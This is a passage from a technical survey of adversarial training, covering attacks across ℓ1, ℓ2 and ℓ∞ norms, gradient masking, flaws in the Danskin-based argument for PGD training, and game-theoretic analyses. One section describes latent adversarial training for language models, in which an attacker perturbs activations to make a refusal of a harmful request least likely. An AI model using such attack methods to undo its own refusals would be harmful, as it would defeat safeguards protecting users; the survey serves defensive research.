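Four months later, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) dropped the ℓ∞ limit and used an attack that keeps the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of the change small, which concentrates it on fewer pixels. Sharma and Chen made their examples on three undefended networks and transferred them to the MIT network. The examples fooled it on 94.5% of 1,000 test images, with an average ℓ2 size of 4.19. This is hard to reconcile with good accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 4.5, especially since the attack didn't use the MIT network's gradients.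 It doesn't contradict the ℓ∞ result, because the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found much smaller perturbations. They ran many attacks on each image and recorded the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. These are the medians:

| Attack | Ordinary network | MIT network |
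|---|---|---|
| Small gradient steps, as in PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepFool, another gradient attack | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Boundary Attack, without gradients | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Best of all ℓ2 attacks | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted class. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong, then moves back toward the original while keeping the answer wrong. It did about as well as the gradient attacks on the ordinary network, but on the MIT network it found perturbations less than a third as large as those the gradient attacks found. The 2017 paper's plot implied a median perturbation size above 5, and Schott and colleagues attributed the difference to the paper's lack of such an attack.

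The ℓ∞ training still helped a little. Against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.5, the MIT network classified 35% of images correctly under all the attacks, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. But the MIT network did worse than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. The median number of pixels needed to cause a misclassification was four, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

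### How ℓ∞ training hides gradients in other norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the failure to the thresholding filters in the network's first layer. In the MIT network, two of these filters switch on when a pixel exceeds about 0.3, and one when it exceeds about 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can push few of them across a threshold. The loss inside that ℓ∞ ball is flat but smooth, and PGD works well there.

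An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can push about 40 black pixels just past 0.3, or turn four white, but the gradient gives PGD no useful information about which pixels to choose. At a black pixel, the gradient through the thresholding filters is zero. The layer's other filters pass a little gradient, but they are very weak, and the thresholding filters override them as soon as they switch on.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on their own network, which had the MIT design and the same ℓ∞ training. Against ℓ2 perturbations of size 2, it kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. Against ℓ1 perturbations of size 10, it kept 66.9% under a gradient attack but 15.0% under a gradient-free one. Under all attacks combined, it was hardly more robust than an ordinary network to ℓ2 perturbations (11.3% compared with 8.5%) and no more robust to ℓ1 perturbations (12.1% compared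 with 12.4%).

Schott and colleagues had described the MIT network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh thought this somewhat unfair, because the network was trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations and does so. That is a reasonable defence of the ℓ∞ result but not of the ℓ2 result, which PGD had measured wrongly.

They also trained a network directly on ℓ2 PGD examples. It kept 74.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and 71.8% under all ℓ2 attacks, so its robustness was real. Yet the ℓ∞-trained network had scored higher under the same PGD attack. Judged only by loss on ℓ2 PGD examples, the thresholding filters are the better solution, even though they leave the network almost defenceless. The ℓ2 training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss on these examples, which made the network far more robust.

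### Training on three norms at once

An obvious remedy is to enlarge S, which Sharma and Chen tried by retraining the MNIST network with a larger ε. At ε = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% with or without an attack. Ones make up the same share of the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to classify every image as a one. The training caused this failure rather than the size of S, since certified training at ε = 0.4 has produced networks that classify most clean images correctly.

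Tramèr and Boneh instead added the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls to S. For each training image, they ran a gradient attack in each norm, then trained either on the example with the highest loss (the "max" strategy) or on all three examples (the "avg" strategy). Both strategies take about three times as much computation as training on one norm. Standard PGD works badly under an ℓ1 limit because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only one pixel, so they wrote a variant that changes many pixels per step.

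With the "max" strategy, no single gradient attack in any of the three norms brought the resulting MNIST network's accuracy below 70%. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 59.7%, 16 points lower than ℓ2 PGD did. When an image counted as an error if any attack succeeded, including the gradient-free ones, accuracy was 52.4%. The network had learned thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attacks, and those thresholds masked the gradients used by attacks in the other two norms.

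This is strong evidence against the claim that training against PGD protects a network from all gradient attacks. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, but a first-order attacker can still run it, as with Square Attack, and the gap between it and PGD was much wider than Square Attack's. PGD's success in the ℓ∞ experiments of 2017 therefore depended partly on the choice of S. On MNIST, adding two more balls to S was enough to make the training objective favor masking.

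Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found the same problem in many MNIST networks trained with a wide range of settings. Nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks in the three norms, but when they added one gradient-free attack, only about 10% of the "max" networks kept more than 40%.

Their own method, multi steepest descent, merges the three attacks into one. At every step, it works out the best move under each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result into its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. An attack can therefore take an ℓ∞ step, then an ℓ1 step, then another ℓ∞ step, whereas the "max" strategy has to follow one norm from start to finish. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images, including gradient-free attacks:

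| Dataset | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| | "Max" | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| | Merged attack | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| | ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| | "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
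| | Merged attack | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The merged attack's lead on MNIST is probably smaller than it looks. Tramèr and Boneh's own "max" network scored 52.4% at the same limits, ten points more than Maini and colleagues' copy of the method, though the two groups didn't run identical attacks. The new method was easier to tune, since about 40% of its training runs passed 50%.

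On CIFAR-10, training against all three norms lowered clean accuracy by only 2.2 points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.7 compared with ℓ∞ training, and it tripled accuracy under all attacks. On MNIST, it lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by nearly 28 points.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network also did almost as well under ℓ2 attacks as the ℓ2-trained one. This is less surprising given how small the ℓ2 perturbations were. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only 0.009, well inside the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. The ℓ∞ training helped much less against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12, which can change a dozen values from one extreme to the other.

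### Why one network may not be able to resist everything

Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial problem in which every input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus random noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. One alone is nearly useless, but their sum has an average of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature and change the sum's average from 300y to −300y, but can't flip the strong feature, which requires a change of 2. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum by at most 2.

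Suppose the classifier receives an input with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. It could be a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. The two are statistically identical, so any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. If both labels are equally common, the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, the same as random guessing.

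Real images don't divide so neatly into strong and weak features, and the measured trade-off is much milder. On CIFAR-10, separate networks, each trained against one attack, reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 perturbations of about 7.8. A single network can't be expected to beat 66.2% against both attacks, and the "max" network reached 61.1%. That network classified all its training examples correctly, so it may have memorized them because it lacked features that resist both attacks.

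### Rotations, shifts and unforeseen changes

A small rotation or shift barely alters how an image looks, but it can change many pixels by a large amount. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, used such changes to fool image classifiers. An attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so trying every combination on a fine grid is practical. They found that this grid search works much better than following the gradient, so this is another case where a first-order attack is not the strongest.

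Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Their ℓ∞-trained networks kept 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 8.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0% and 5.9% for ordinary networks. Networks trained on rotations and shifts kept 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on both datasets.

Training on both types of perturbation worked better than training on three norms. The "max" networks kept 83.8% accuracy on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ perturbation or a rotation and shift. Accuracy fell to 62.6% and 56.0% when the attacker could also mix the two, for instance by combining a half-size rotation with half-size ℓ∞ noise. The networks had trained on both types but never on a mixture. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy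 less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits another of their proofs, that for a linear classifier such a mixture is no stronger than the better of its two parts.

A trainer can add more perturbations to S, but can't list everything an attacker might try. In the 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a test from eighteen new attacks that don't fit in any norm ball, such as artificial snow optimized to cause errors. They found that the usual measures of robustness don't capture how well a network resists these attacks, and that some other training methods protect against them better than standard adversarial training.

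### Are norm balls a good model of attackers?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on small perturbations had little to do with security. They found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice.

Real attackers usually have more freedom than small perturbations allow. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a strange border to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. Papers on small perturbations often mentioned an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier and always works. Signs also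 fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues added that norm balls are a poor model even of changes that people don't notice. A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but it turns some black pixels in an MNIST image white, an ℓ∞ change of 1. Two altered images at the same ℓ2 distance from the original can also look very different, one nearly perfect and the other obviously damaged.

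The usual defense of norm balls is that they are a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes can normally make small ones too, so a network that fails inside the ball will also fail against that attacker. Norm balls are also precisely defined, so researchers can compare attacks and prove results. The MIT group never presented them as a full description of what attackers can do. Its 2017 paper called robustness to well-defined classes of attack a stepping stone and left broader measures of visual similarity to future work.

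The reply is right, but passing the minimum test can make a network worse against other attackers. Suppose an attacker has ten random, unaltered photographs and succeeds if the network misclassifies any of them. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper was right on 95.2% of clean images, so the attacker would succeed about 39% of the time. The PGD-trained network was right on 87.3%, which raises the attacker's success rate to about 74%. Whether adversarial training improves security therefore depends on which attacker is more likely. Gilmer and colleagues similarly doubted that making a network more robust to invisible changes to stop signs was worth lower accuracy on ordinary signs.

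### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't take the small steps between them that PGD needs. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might raise the loss, because each replacement is a large jump. Searching over whole sequences requires testing many candidates, which is very slow to repeat for every training example.

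Inside the model, however, everything is continuous. The first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and each later layer turns these into new lists called hidden activations. A trainer can therefore let the attacker perturb those numbers instead of the text. If h stands for the layers up to the chosen point and g for the rest, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

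PGD can solve the inner problem as it does for images. For a harmful request x, the desired output y might be a refusal, and the attacker looks for the δ that makes the refusal least likely. Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to hidden activations.

The set S no longer directly represents what an attacker can do. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, and most changes to the text lie far outside a small ball. An attacker can also add tokens, which isn't a perturbation of the existing embeddings. Even an exact solution to the inner problem would therefore guarantee nothing about real prompts. The method is useful only if robustness extends beyond the perturbations used in training, and for images it often doesn't.

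Early results on language models were encouraging. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared training with perturbed hidden activations to training with perturbed inputs, on image and text tasks. Perturbing activations usually gave better robustness to types of attack not used in training, and better performance on clean data.

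In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion weights on perturbed embeddings. The models became substantially more robust to attacks made of real text, even though they had not trained on such attacks. A model could do well on this objective by refusing every request, so one version of the method adds a second loss on harmless conversations. The researchers reported that the models stayed useful.

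In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) had the attacker steer the model toward a specific harmful answer instead of just away from the good one. Their models resisted attacks better than a model trained on adversarial text, and the training took orders of magnitude less computation.

Training with continuous perturbations still leaves some weaknesses that text attacks can exploit. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches by applying continuous perturbations to prompts whose text had already been altered. It counted a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded on it, much as AutoAttack does for images. By that measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests and the combined training failed on fewer than 20%. The combined training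 took about as long as training with continuous perturbations alone.

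## Does training on PGD examples reduce the worst-case loss?

Each update in PGD adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacked images, but the attacker can pick new perturbations once the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues argued that the update still lowers the worst-case loss, based on a corollary they drew from a 1960s theorem. The corollary is false, although the theorem itself is correct.

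### Danskin's theorem

For a single image x with label y, write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the trainer moves the weights a short way in some direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

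Here S*(θ) contains every perturbation that gives the highest loss at the current weights. The dot product is the rate at which the loss changes for one fixed perturbation, and φ changes at the largest of these rates. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ ball is. It also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to exist and be continuous.

If only one perturbation is worst, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. For a small enough step, the attacker's response changes the loss much less than the step itself does, so the trainer can ignore that response. The linear model with weights (2, −1) had only one worst perturbation, and the update lowered its worst-case loss.

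The MIT group's Corollary A.2 leaves out the condition that the worst perturbation is unique. According to the corollary, stepping against the gradient at any perturbation with the highest loss lowers the worst-case loss φ, as long as that gradient isn't zero. To prove this, the group set h equal to the gradient. The maximum in Danskin's formula then includes the term h·h = ‖h‖², so φ increases in the direction h at a rate of at least ‖h‖², which is positive. They concluded that −h is a descent direction, meaning φ falls along it.

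The proof shows only that φ rises along h. If φ were smooth, it would therefore fall along −h. But φ is a maximum of several functions, so it can have a sharp minimum from which it rises in both directions. Applying Danskin's formula to −h gives a rate of change of at least −‖h‖², which doesn't rule out a rise.

### Two perturbations that tie

A training step on a PGD example can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss. The gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). PGD finds the first perturbation, so the trainer moves the weights in the direction −(1, 0). The first loss falls at a rate of 1, but the second changes at a rate of −(1, 0)·(−1, 1) = 1, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't prevent it.

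Stepping against the second gradient doesn't work either, because the first loss then rises at a rate of 1. The average of the two gradients is (0, 0.5), and a step against it lowers the second loss but leaves the first unchanged. The shortest vector in the gradients' convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages) is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). A step against this vector lowers both losses at a rate of 0.2.

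For any number of tied perturbations, let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of their loss gradients. Every gradient in the hull has a dot product with v of at least ‖v‖², because otherwise some mixture of that gradient and v would be shorter than v. A small enough step along −v therefore lowers every tied loss, unless v is zero, in which case no direction lowers them all at a positive rate.

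The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) give an even simpler counterexample. With one weight θ and a loss of θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so an attacker may return δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. A gradient descent step then makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss. This disproves the corollary, but θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the worst-case loss. In the two-weight example, there is a better step than the one the corollary gives.

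### A corrected step

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) reported the error and gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises at any learning rate. It also proposed a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples for the same image, computes the weight gradient for each, and looks for the best mixture of the gradients. DDi takes more computation than a single attack, and it guarantees descent only if the attacks have found all the perturbations that matter.

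On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD and improved robustness faster early in training. But the networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalization. On ordinary networks, which use ReLUs and batch normalization, Latorre and colleagues found that PGD training still performs better, and they wrote that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, says in the lecture slides that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

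The example with two weights suggests one reason. If the trainer keeps using a learning rate of 0.1 and the attacker always returns the worse perturbation, the losses change as follows:

| Step | Trainer steps against | First loss | Second loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | First gradient | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Second gradient | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | First gradient | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
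| 4 | Second gradient | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | First gradient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The worst-case loss rises at first but is 0.1 lower after five steps. Five steps against the shortest vector, with the same learning rate, would also lower it by 0.1. The attacker returned the first perturbation three times and the second twice, so the trainer ended up using the 60–40 mixture without calculating it.

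If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, any vector in the convex hull of the gradients at the tied worst perturbations is a subgradient. Stepping against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a small enough step always brings the weights closer to the minimum. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) applies Danskin's theorem this way to linear models, and describes each update as a subgradient step, which is a true gradient step only if the worst perturbation is unique. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so the argument is only suggestive there.

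The other likely reason is that tied perturbations don't always conflict. The corollary's step fails only if the chosen gradient has a zero or negative dot product with the gradient of another tied perturbation. Perturbations of the same image all lower the true class's score relative to the others, so their gradients may well point in broadly similar directions. Neither reason explains why PGD would do better than DDi.

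Ties are probably common, at least approximate ones. The 2017 experiments found widely separated maxima with similar losses, and Cevher's seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* showed the same pattern, stating that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. A near-tie can also raise the worst-case loss if the step is too long. If the second loss in the example had started at 0.99, a step of 0.1 would still have raised the worst case to 1.09, and only a learning rate below 0.01 would have lowered it.

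Training also tends to create ties, because repeatedly lowering the highest peak in the loss eventually brings it level with the next one, as happened at step 5. Some theorists avoid this problem by assuming there are no ties. For example, *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) requires a unique worst perturbation for every image and every setting of the weights. It leaves ties to future work and notes that they would need a different framework.

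### Inexact attacks and kinks

Even a corrected corollary would apply only if the attacker found a true worst case. PGD finds local maxima, and in training it may not reach those. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that people generally stop the attack after only a few steps. Maini and colleagues wrote that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact, though the training seems to work in practice.

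Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD may end at a local maximum and offered a way around this. One can draw a smaller region S′ around that maximum in which no perturbation has a higher loss. Danskin's theorem then applies to an attacker restricted to S′, so if the maximum is unique there, the update lowers that attacker's worst-case loss. But the real attacker can use any perturbation in S, and the argument doesn't prevent the loss from rising outside S′.

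Madry et al. also acknowledged that ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. They argued that this wouldn't matter in practice because the kinks take up no volume, so training would never land exactly on one. That is reasonable for the weights, which move without regard to the kinks, but less convincing for the perturbation, because the attacker is looking for a maximum of the loss, and a function made of nearly straight pieces often peaks where two pieces meet.

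For example, suppose the loss is 1 − |δ − θ|, where θ is one weight and δ is the change to one pixel. The loss peaks at δ = θ, where it always equals 1. If PGD stops slightly to the left of the peak, the gradient with respect to θ is −1, so the trainer increases θ. This lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, as expected from the MIT group's argument. But it also moves the peak to the right without lowering it, so the worst-case loss is still 1 as long as the peak stays within the perturbation set.

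### The falling training loss

The MIT group also presented experimental evidence. They plotted the loss on PGD examples during training, saw it fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and concluded that they were "successfully solving our original optimization problem". The CIFAR-10 curve also drops sharply wherever they reduced the learning rate. Such drops would occur if training were alternating between perturbations with nearly equal loss, because shorter steps overshoot less, but they also occur in ordinary training.

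But the plotted loss is only what PGD could reach, so it could fall because the network had become robust or because PGD had become worse at attacking it. The group's own results show that testing with the training attack can be misleading. After training on FGSM examples, their wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images but none of the PGD-altered ones.

The complete verifiers provide much better evidence. On small MNIST networks, they show that training on PGD examples can greatly reduce the true worst-case error, even though no theorem guarantees it. For large networks trained this way, the evidence is that stronger attacks such as AutoAttack fail.

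### Separate goals for the attacker and the trainer

In the min-max problem, the trainer and the attacker both optimize the cross-entropy loss as a substitute for classification error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution is sound for the trainer but not for the attacker. A misclassified image always has a loss of at least 0.69, so a trainer who makes the loss small also makes errors rare. But an image can have a loss far above 0.69 and still get the right label, so an attacker who makes the loss large may not cause an error.

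With ten classes, suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

- The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network is right, with a loss of 2.21.
- The second gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The network is wrong, with a loss of 0.71.

When a correctly classified perturbed input has a higher loss than a misclassified one, an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will always choose the first and miss the adversarial example. This conflict between maximizing loss and causing an error gets worse with more classes, because the network can then be right while giving the true class a lower probability. With two classes there is no conflict, since raising the loss shifts probability from the true class to the only alternative.

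Robey and colleagues gave the attacker a different objective, the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the true class. This margin is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher than the true class. In the example, the first perturbation gives a margin of ln(0.10/0.11), or −0.10, for the eight wrong classes at 0.10, and ln(0.09/0.11), or −0.20, for the remaining wrong class. The second perturbation gives a margin of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, so the attacker now correctly chooses the second. If the highest margin over all perturbations and wrong classes is zero or less, the image has no adversarial example.

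The BETA ("best targeted attack") method runs a separate gradient search toward each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the highest margin. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy loss on that perturbation. Because the attacker and trainer optimize different quantities, the game is no longer zero-sum.

A worst-case loss below 0.69 still rules out adversarial examples, so the paper overstates its case when it says that the usual formulation voids all guarantees of robustness. But this guarantee is often too loose to be useful, because an average worst-case loss above 0.69 is compatible with an attacker fooling the network on every image. The trainer may also devote updates to perturbations like the first one above while the network remains vulnerable to the second.

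The researchers compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network. They tested each network at its best point in training, chosen on held-out images, and again at the end. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any one of five attacks.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training |
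|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps each, BETA's advantage at the best point in training is only 0.7 percentage points, though its clean accuracy is also 1.7 points higher. The difference is much larger at the end of training, because the PGD-trained network showed robust overfitting and the BETA-trained one barely did. BETA also used nine times as many gradient computations per image, because it takes ten steps toward each of nine wrong classes, or 90 in total, while PGD takes only ten.

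BETA was also effective as an attack. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps from one start came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack. But with the same number of steps and starts, the targeted version of Auto-PGD did slightly better than BETA on eight of the networks and equally well on the ninth. Auto-PGD's version already targeted each wrong class in turn, so BETA's main practical idea wasn't new for attacks, though its use in training was more novel.

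The conflict between loss and error also seems to have mattered little for the original MIT networks, since PGD worked better against them with cross-entropy than with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the largest of BETA's margins.

### Does training settle down?

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the weights can fail to converge during adversarial training, even for a linear classifier. In their game, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, the trainer then fits the best weights for the perturbed data, and the two keep alternating.

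Suppose a feature has an average of 0.1 for inputs labelled +1 and −0.1 for inputs labelled −1, and the attacker can change it by ε = 0.3. If its weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature for +1 inputs and raises it for −1 inputs. The averages become −0.2 and 0.2, so the positive weight now favours the wrong label, and the trainer switches to a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the changes, which makes the averages 0.4 and −0.4, and the trainer switches back to a positive weight.

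This can happen to every feature whose average is smaller than ε. The full theorem covers data much like Tramèr and Boneh's, with many weak features and one strong one that the attacker can't flip. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the model relies on the weak features in every round, and its weights never converge.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts the weak feature by 0.1, which makes its average zero for both labels. The feature then carries no useful information, so the trainer gives it a weight of zero, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier and that it ignores all such weak features. Alternating play misses this equilibrium because the attacker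 uses the full shift of 0.3 whenever the weight isn't zero.

Unlike the trainer in this game, a real adversarial trainer takes one small step after each attack instead of refitting the model completely. In the linear game, the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, so a trainer who takes small steps would bring the weak feature's weight down toward zero and then overshoot by about one step. Reducing the learning rate shrinks the cycle. The trainer can also avoid the cycle by putting the exact formula for the worst-case loss into the objective, which Balcan and colleagues proved leads to a robust classifier. Deep networks have no such formula, and their loss isn't convex.

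Training images can also conflict with each other. *AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the images as players in a game, each lowering its own loss through the shared weights. Within a batch they form a potential game, meaning a single function falls whenever a player lowers its own loss. Gradient descent handles such games well. Images in different batches may not have such a function, and the updates can then go in circles, with each batch undoing another's progress, so even the training loss may not converge.

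As a remedy, Xu and colleagues find images that conflict in this way and put them in the same batch. They report that this improves both accuracy and robustness when added to existing methods. But ordinary training also alternates between batches with conflicting gradients, and it usually works well if the learning rate shrinks over time. The proof shows that cycles can occur, but not that they are what limits large robust networks.

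The most precise description of the training process so far covers much simpler models. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studied models that depend on the input only through one weighted sum, trained on random Gaussian data with a fresh example at every step. As the input dimension grows, the randomness averages out, and a system of differential equations predicts how the worst-case loss changes during training.

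In the simplest case, a linear model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ν can shift the prediction by up to ν‖w‖, where w is the list of weights. If the prediction was off by r before the attack, the worst-case loss is (|r| + ν‖w‖)². Sabelli proved that no constant learning rate guarantees that training on this loss brings the weights closer to the best solution at every step. Ordinary least squares does have such learning rates if the data contain no noise.

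The difference arises near a perfect fit. In ordinary training, the error shrinks to zero, and the updates shrink with it. Under attack, an error of ν‖w‖ remains even if the model fits the clean data perfectly, so the updates stay large and can overshoot. At a perfect fit, pushing the prediction up also raises the loss exactly as much as pushing it down. The gradient steps for these two attacks move the weights in opposite directions along the input, and their only shared effect is to make the weights smaller. Sabelli's equations apply only until training reaches a point where Danskin's theorem fails.

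Training can still converge in this model, and when it does, the final weights are those of ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Sabelli also compared two ideal ways of setting the learning rate, one that lowers the worst-case loss as much as possible at the next step and one that brings the weights as close as possible to the best solution. Lowering the worst-case loss as much as possible at each step can make slower progress toward that solution, especially when some inputs vary much more than others.

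## Would a cheaper attack do as well in training?

Most of the computation in PGD adversarial training goes into the attack, so a one-step attack would make training several times faster. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues advised trainers to "use the strongest possible adversary". Their main evidence was that the wide CIFAR-10 network they trained on FGSM examples withstood FGSM but misclassified every test image altered by PGD. Later researchers found that one-step attacks can work in training with some precautions.

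### How a network can beat FGSM without becoming robust

The MIT group blamed label leaking, a term from Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation and changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the perturbation can form a pattern that reveals the class. A network can learn to recognize that pattern instead of the object. The usual sign of this is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones.

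Training with FGSM can also curve the loss so that the attack misses the peak. In the earlier one-pixel example, FGSM jumped past the peak to a point where the loss was lower than on the clean image. A trainer who uses FGSM measures only that low loss and has no reason to change the weights, even though the loss at the peak is still too high. Curving the loss this way is often easier than lowering it everywhere. It is harder when ε is small, because the loss is then nearly linear across the whole perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD in that case.

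### Free and fast training

In the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The trainer updates the weights and the perturbation together, so it needs no separate attack. It repeats this on the same batch, eight times for CIFAR-10, and the perturbation builds up as the weights change. To compensate, the trainer goes through the dataset an eighth as many times. Training took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training, and the network was 46.3% accurate under 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

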